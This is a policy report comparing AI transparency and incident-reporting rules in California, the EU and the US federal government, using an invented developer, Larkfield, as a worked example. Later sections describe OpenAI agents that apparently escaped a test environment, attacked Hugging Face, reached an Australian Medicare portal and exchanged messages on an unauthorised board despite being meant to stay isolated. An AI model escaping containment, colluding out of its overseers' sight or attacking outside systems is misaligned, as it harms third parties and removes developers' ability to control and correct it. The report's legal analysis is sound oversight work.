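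A restricted release can fall under California's SB 53 but not its AB 2013. SB 53 applies as soon as a single outsider can use the model, while AB 2013 applies only when the system is publicly available. If Larkfield offered Heron 2 only to five chosen banks, it would have to publish the transparency report but probably not the training-data document.

The two laws also treat updates differently. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. An update could meet that definition without meeting the criteria in the developer's own safety framework. The developer would then have to revise its account of the training data but would not have to publish a new transparency report. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so anyone enforcing it has to rely on other laws, such as California's general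 ban on unfair business practices.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the market to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, the developer gives the amount of data in broad ranges, describes the main sources, and explains how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. For material scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by volume. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less.

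The company must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, or by August 2027 if the model was there before August 2025. One paying customer in the EU is enough to trigger the duty. In the Larkfield example, the company would therefore have to publish a summary of its training data if the five banks were in Frankfurt, but probably not if they were in San Francisco.

### Documents for European customers

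Article 53 also requires a model's provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These companies, known as downstream providers, need to understand the model well enough to meet their legal duties. They are entitled to information on the model's architecture, number of parameters, accepted inputs and outputs, maximum input length and training data. The model's provider may still protect its trade secrets and other confidential business information.

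A German software firm building a claims-handling tool on Heron 2 should therefore be able to learn roughly how large the model is, which Larkfield's Californian report doesn't reveal. A German company that only bought chat accounts for its staff would have no right to this information. The software firm doesn't have to publish what it receives, and Larkfield could make it promise not to.

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice record this information in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks who may receive each entry: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models), national authorities, or downstream providers. Only the AI Office and national authorities may receive details of training compute and energy use, and only on request. Signatories promise to publish contact details for such requests, and normally to answer a downstream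 provider's request for further information within 14 days. The Code encourages them to consider making the documentation public but does not require it.

The public's access to safety information depends on a different chapter of the Code, the one for models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety framework and of their Model Report, the safety document they send to the AI Office, but only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The chapter sets no date for publication. It also waives the commitment for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means that it poses no more risk than a model whose risks the developer has already assessed.

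When the commitment applies, the summary of the Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, so a European customer may find no public account of a model's safety tests. California's rule is firmer because a large developer must publish the four summaries, however brief, for every new frontier model it deploys.

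The EU's fines are much larger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fines apply to breaches of the Act, not the Code, so a provider more clearly risks a fine by omitting a training-data summary than by omitting a safety summary.

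### The dispute over detail

Critics think these laws require developers to disclose too little. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill that became SB 53. The transparency report falls short of the "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" that the Legislature's findings call for. It is mandatory, but each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two companies can both report that a model reached no threshold after measuring different things.

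Readers also have few ways to check what developers tell them. Ziosi describes SB 53 as an attempt to trust developers to manage risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify the claims. But the statute doesn't provide for any routine check of a transparency report against the underlying test data. The Attorney General can sue over a false report, but first needs a reason to suspect it.

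Developers reply that detail helps rivals and attackers. For example, a table of scores for each type of cyberattack would show a criminal which model to use for which attack. AEI's objection to prescriptive rules also applies to writing detailed tests into a statute, since the tests may become outdated as the technology changes.

The reply is persuasive for only some of the missing information. Publishing the number of attempts a model had at each task, whether its safeguards were on, or the name of the outside evaluator would help readers judge how far to trust a result, while giving an attacker very little. Parameter counts are more commercially sensitive, but the EU already expects developers to share them with business customers, subject to trade secret protections. If the law required fuller reports, developers could still use the redaction rule to withhold dangerous details, but they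 would have to acknowledge each omission and give a reason for it. They can now avoid doing so by writing a short summary.

A law could require every developer to explain how it tests its models without prescribing the tests. That requirement would go out of date much more slowly than a fixed list, which could push developers to prepare their models for tests that no longer measure anything important.

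California is considering changes to its AI safety laws. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on who may audit AI companies. Neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to implement the two laws faster and convened an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. The recommendations do not change section 22757.12, which only the Legislature can amend.

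## What developers have published in practice

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law required a company to publish a safety report on a new frontier model. Developers published them because they had promised to, or because their competitors did. Some reports were weeks late, and at least one never appeared. Since the law took effect, the main dispute in California has been whether OpenAI's reports match its published framework.

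### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering each model's abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and risks to society. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

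That phrase is open to interpretation. Nobody defined "significant", and a model sold privately to a few customers is arguably not a "public" release. Nobody set a deadline either, so a company whose report is a month late has not clearly broken its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a separate passage that sets out the scope. In July 2023, the commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier.

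In the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to publish reports on new models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model since then is covered, but if the frontier moves with each release, a developer has to report only on a model that surpasses all others. In September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". This still exempts a cheaper or faster model that is less powerful than the developer's best, however capable it is. The companies also promised to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a developer could now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced the reporting commitment.

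The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework, assess risks before deployment, and be publicly transparent about how they did so, but they did not promise a report on each model. They could withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges what is disproportionate. Elon Musk's company xAI signed at Seoul but had not signed the White House commitments.

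### Two attempts to measure disclosure

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them about public reporting, and scored all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

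A zero here means a company showed no public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise privately, and Wang and colleagues point out that only the reporting commitment obliged companies to make anything public. The scores for weight security are therefore weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights. The method works better for the reporting commitment, since failing to publish a report breaks the promise if the model was in scope. But the indicators don't measure delay, so a report published months after its model's release could earn the same point as one published the same day.

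The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to model testing and effects on the economy. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven supplied their own reports. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

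| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | about 41 | 95 |

The 17-point fall from 2024 to 2025 overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which scored 14. The 2024 average was also higher because the researchers asked every company for a report, and companies responded by releasing new information on more than 16 indicators on average. Some companies supplied no report in 2025, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

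Some of the decline in scores is real, though. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. In a few cases, companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business. Many of the indicators concern matters such as energy use and data labour, so the score doesn't mean that IBM's safety reports are the best. The five Frontier Model Forum members that were scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. On safety tests, which matter most for SB 53, they found that companies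 usually publish results but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

### Three disputed releases in 2025

| Model | Released | First safety results published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (model card) | 22 |
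| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 (web page, no system card) | 30 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (model card) | 42 |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a model card, first to subscribers and developers and within days to anyone with a free account. Google explained that it regarded an experimental release as a way to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card two months earlier than this rule required, since the model did not become generally available until 17 June.

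Critics answered that the public was using the model, regardless of what Google called it. By 4 April, twelve days before the card, Google was charging developers for access. Policy researchers complained that the card was thin and did not mention Google's safety framework. A fuller version followed later in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting. The White House wording is the better basis for the complaint, because Google promised there to report on new models and had just announced this one as its most intelligent yet. However, that wording sets no deadline for reporting.

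OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it first sold only through its API. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that system cards were voluntary but called them the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Others objected that GPT-4.1 was more capable than earlier OpenAI models that had received cards, and that risk grows with capability. A month later OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page reported standard tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, which are no substitute for an account of dangerous capabilities.

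OpenAI's argument fits the White House commitments only if "frontier" means the most capable models available at the time of a release, because OpenAI was already selling stronger models by then. The argument fails if the term refers to the frontier as of July 2023, which was GPT-4.

xAI offered no public reason for releasing Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that the other large developers' practices had flaws too, but that they at least documented some safety testing. Both men worked for competitors, though the missing document was easy for anyone to confirm. xAI had also missed its own deadline in May for a final safety framework, and published one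 on the same day as the card.

SB 53 did not yet apply, but it would have changed how these explanations were judged. The Act has no exemption for "experimental" models, so Google would have had to show that it gave outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which is hard to argue when those outsiders were paying customers. OpenAI's claim was about GPT-4.1's ability relative to other models, but the Act counts training compute, which OpenAI has not published. xAI would have owed a report on the day of release, because outside estimates put Grok 4 well above the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations.

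### The 2026 releases and the Midas Project's allegations

OpenAI published system cards for its main releases of 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, although it offered that model only to selected organisations. Earlier, critics had complained that GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 had no system cards at all. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has instead compared OpenAI's cards with the company's own rules, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the rules they set for themselves.

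The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. At that level, the policy requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

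OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that its policy was ambiguous and said the GPT-5.3-Codex system card had clarified it. The model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's internal experts agreed, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

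Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the policy did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

The critics have the stronger case on procedure. If the card changed the policy, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only explained what the policy had always meant, the dispute is about the original wording, and OpenAI's honest belief in its reading may not protect it, because the Act's good-faith defence covers false statements and does not mention departures from a framework. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that judgment depends on indirect tests and on the opinions of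 OpenAI's staff.

In May OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI said it explained how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new policy has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and giving it a tier from one to three in each.

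The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in the year. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project objected that this older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the newer document explained how its existing practices met the law.

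Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's answer whether it ever assigned the tiers, but SB 53 covers both cases. If OpenAI assigned them but didn't publish them, the more likely breach is of the duty to summarise its assessment results in a transparency report. If it never assigned them, it departed from its own framework.

The law also treats the categories differently. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control but not harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code does list, so a missing manipulation tier is a weaker basis for a penalty in California. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each model, and $12 million if it counted one for each of the twelve missing tiers.

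Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, finds the alleged breaches embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own rules and then have to follow them. Because companies write their own rules, a company that makes vague promises is much harder to catch than one whose promises are specific enough for critics to check. OpenAI could avoid a repeat of the September allegation by publishing the tiers, or by deleting them from its framework and justifying the change.

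### Enforcement in California

The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating the February allegation. By early December 2026, no penalty against OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53 had become public, and no court had ruled on either of the Midas Project's claims.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53. State Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

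California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The case still bears on disclosure because the state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a further claim that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

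OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out his company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times as large. However, Californian courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, which could make the total very large for a company with so many users. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of another statute to support its claim.

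### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

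The other set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so a missing one is an easy breach to detect. But models released before August 2025 have a later deadline, so some of these companies may not have been late.

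Sources differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Under the separate rules on models, Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents from a model's provider, and the Act allows fines for ignoring such a request. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

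On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

A month later the Commission was still reviewing the replies from the 30 or more companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests were not findings of a breach, and no fine against a model provider under the AI Act had become public by early December. The AI Office also has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, as Mätzler notes, so customers can report not receiving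 documentation they were due.

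## What only governments are told

Developers tell governments some things they leave out of their public reports. The EU asks for the most information, sometimes about models that do not exist yet. American officials rely mainly on voluntary arrangements and on incident reports that few events trigger.

### The EU's Model Reports

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. The notification must include information showing that the model meets this threshold. The company may argue in the same filing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets, so a notification about a model still in training can stay confidential.

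*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires more documents from companies that sign its safety chapter. They have four weeks from the notification to confirm their safety framework, which must also be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days. For each systemic risk with tiers, the framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models has reached. SB 53 has no counterpart to this estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

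The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. In it, the company argues that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and lists conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The company also describes its safeguards, their limitations, and how it protects the weights. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators or justify not using one. But an evaluator's existing confidentiality obligations still apply, so a restrictive contract could keep some findings from both the AI Office and the public.

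In the report, a signatory also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems, and how later models may differ in what they can do. It must tell the Office about developments that change the wider risk, such as a more efficient way to train across distant computers, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

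Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron 2, learned on 1 September 2026 that the model would pass the EU threshold, and planned to start European sales on 1 March 2027. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 September, confirm its framework by 13 October and share it with the AI Office by 20 October. Officials would have known about Heron 2 for more than five months before the Model Report was due. Larkfield could file that report as late as 22 March, 15 business days after the deadline, if it had already sent the Office an interim version with the main risk argument and the Office thought it was acting in good faith.

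After release, a signatory must update the report when something materially undermines its risk argument. If the signatory itself changes the model, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless a model's abilities have not changed, the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

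A signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it to. It may not redact trade secrets, because Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect them. Under that article, officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. In California, by contrast, a developer may redact trade secrets and doesn't have to send any official the full text.

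The European system therefore gives officials far more information, but they still depend on the company's account. The Code is also voluntary. A company that hasn't signed it must still assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act, but can propose its own way to prove that it has.

### American testing agreements and the June 2026 order

CAISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute later published findings on some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but no statute required it to. CAISI has no statute of its own. A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have given it one, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce,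 according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel for models with advanced hacking skills. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe how it should work. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order envisages that the developer will then work with the government to select "trusted partners" as the next users.

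Under the order, developers would approach the government while a model is still in development, as Just Security points out, and officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives no purpose for the 30 days, but press reports suggested that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities before the model's public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order contains no penalty for developers who don't take part, and it expressly states that it does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement.

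Most of what the administration has built since is secret. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished. The White House finalised the framework in August and invited industry partners to a meeting about it, but the official who confirmed this to reporters gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who could read it, and whether a participating developer could also share its models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

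If the framework did restrict sharing, an American developer's promises to the US government could conflict with its duties to the EU's AI Office.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced the models off public sale and turned the framework into "de facto licensing". PYMNTS reports that the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, calling the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

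The order itself does not compel developers to do anything, and OpenAI said within days that it would take part. But the export controls rest on a separate power that the order's disclaimer does not limit. A developer that has seen the government stop a competitor's product has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Outsiders cannot judge how strong this pressure is while the framework remains secret, and they may not learn that the NSA has designated a model.

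### Deadlines for reporting incidents

SB 53 requires frontier developers of every size to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

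| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | In use by signatories |
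| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | In use by signatories |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | In use by signatories |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | In use by signatories |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Bill in Congress |

The Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because officials who hear of an attack early may still be able to stop it from spreading.

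The triggers differ more than the deadlines do. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

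If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and no one was killed or injured, California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report it. The EU Code would require a report within five days. The federal bill would require one within 72 hours, because it has nearly the same four categories of incident as SB 53 but no requirement of death or injury.

The reporting deadlines also start at different times. Under SB 53, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. In the EU, it starts when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so the company can't wait for its own investigation to finish before reporting. The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks and file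 a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

None of this reaches the public directly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Each year from 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published accounts of the attack on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

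The public therefore knew of the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. Any reporting period for OpenAI is unlikely to have started before 20 July. A 15-day period starting that day would have ended on 4 August, and a five-day period on 25 July.

It is less certain that either deadline applied. Politico reported that the attack fell outside SB 53, which fits the Act's definitions because nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold of $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report relies on the category for deceptive models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI was testing their hacking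 skills, not trying to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. But the Attorney General would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting around its controls, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

The European case is stronger because the Code names cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI has signed the Code, but signing it is a promise rather than a statutory duty. The AI Act separately requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but if only unreleased models took part in the attack, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet cover them. A confidential report to Cal OES or the AI Office would leave no public record, so the lack of a record doesn't show whether OpenAI filed a report.

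The other event involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

SB 53 probably did not require a report in this case either. Access to a government website is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms or involves the kind of deception the Act describes. Even if the Act had applied, the report would have gone to Cal OES, not the Australian government. Australia's own data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify. The operator of the portal might have had that duty, but it hadn't noticed the breach and so could not report it.

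If the access had qualified as an incident, OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline no matter which day in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by at least a week, but only if the law covered unauthorised access that caused no injury and required the report to go to the affected country.

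Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and disclosed it publicly within days, but the Australian government had to wait for the developer to inform it. A legal duty to report would help most when the victim does not detect an attack, because the developer's records may then be the only evidence of it. SB 53 does not cover most such cases.

### Audits, registration and the White House accord

Outside checks can also produce findings that few people see. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. State officials will get the same redacted report as the public, so only the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, will routinely see what the developer removed.

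Developers that register with New York under the RAISE Act don't have to list their models. Registration therefore gives the state a contact at the company, but officials won't learn from it that the company has finished a powerful model and is keeping it for itself.

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

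The findings thus go to the companies' boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories promise that their models won't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. If a model did so again, the directors would learn of it through the accord's four layers, but the government and the victim might not.

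President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now before Congress, would replace much of this patchwork. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the confidential reports that now go to Cal OES. It would also sort developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

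| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

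The bill's spending test would cover companies that SB 53 treats as small. A laboratory with $200 million in yearly revenue that had spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. But a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the bill requires companies to meet both the revenue and spending conditions before they move up.

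Fines would also be heavier. The maximum would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost the developer $30 million. Developers in the lowest tier would face these fines too. Any developer that redacted a public document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

Section 4(d)(3) is the most important clause for secret sales. A developer normally has to publish its transparency report by the time an outsider can use the model. The clause lets it postpone publication when the deployment is "subject to confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security", if it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time the deployment begins. The developer can then wait to publish until it deploys the model without such obligations. The clause has no time limit, does not require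 the customer to be a government body, and leaves "security" undefined. Under the bill, if Larkfield let a private defence contractor use Heron 3 under a secrecy agreement, the Under Secretary would know about the model but the public might never hear of it. SB 53 has no such exception, although it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

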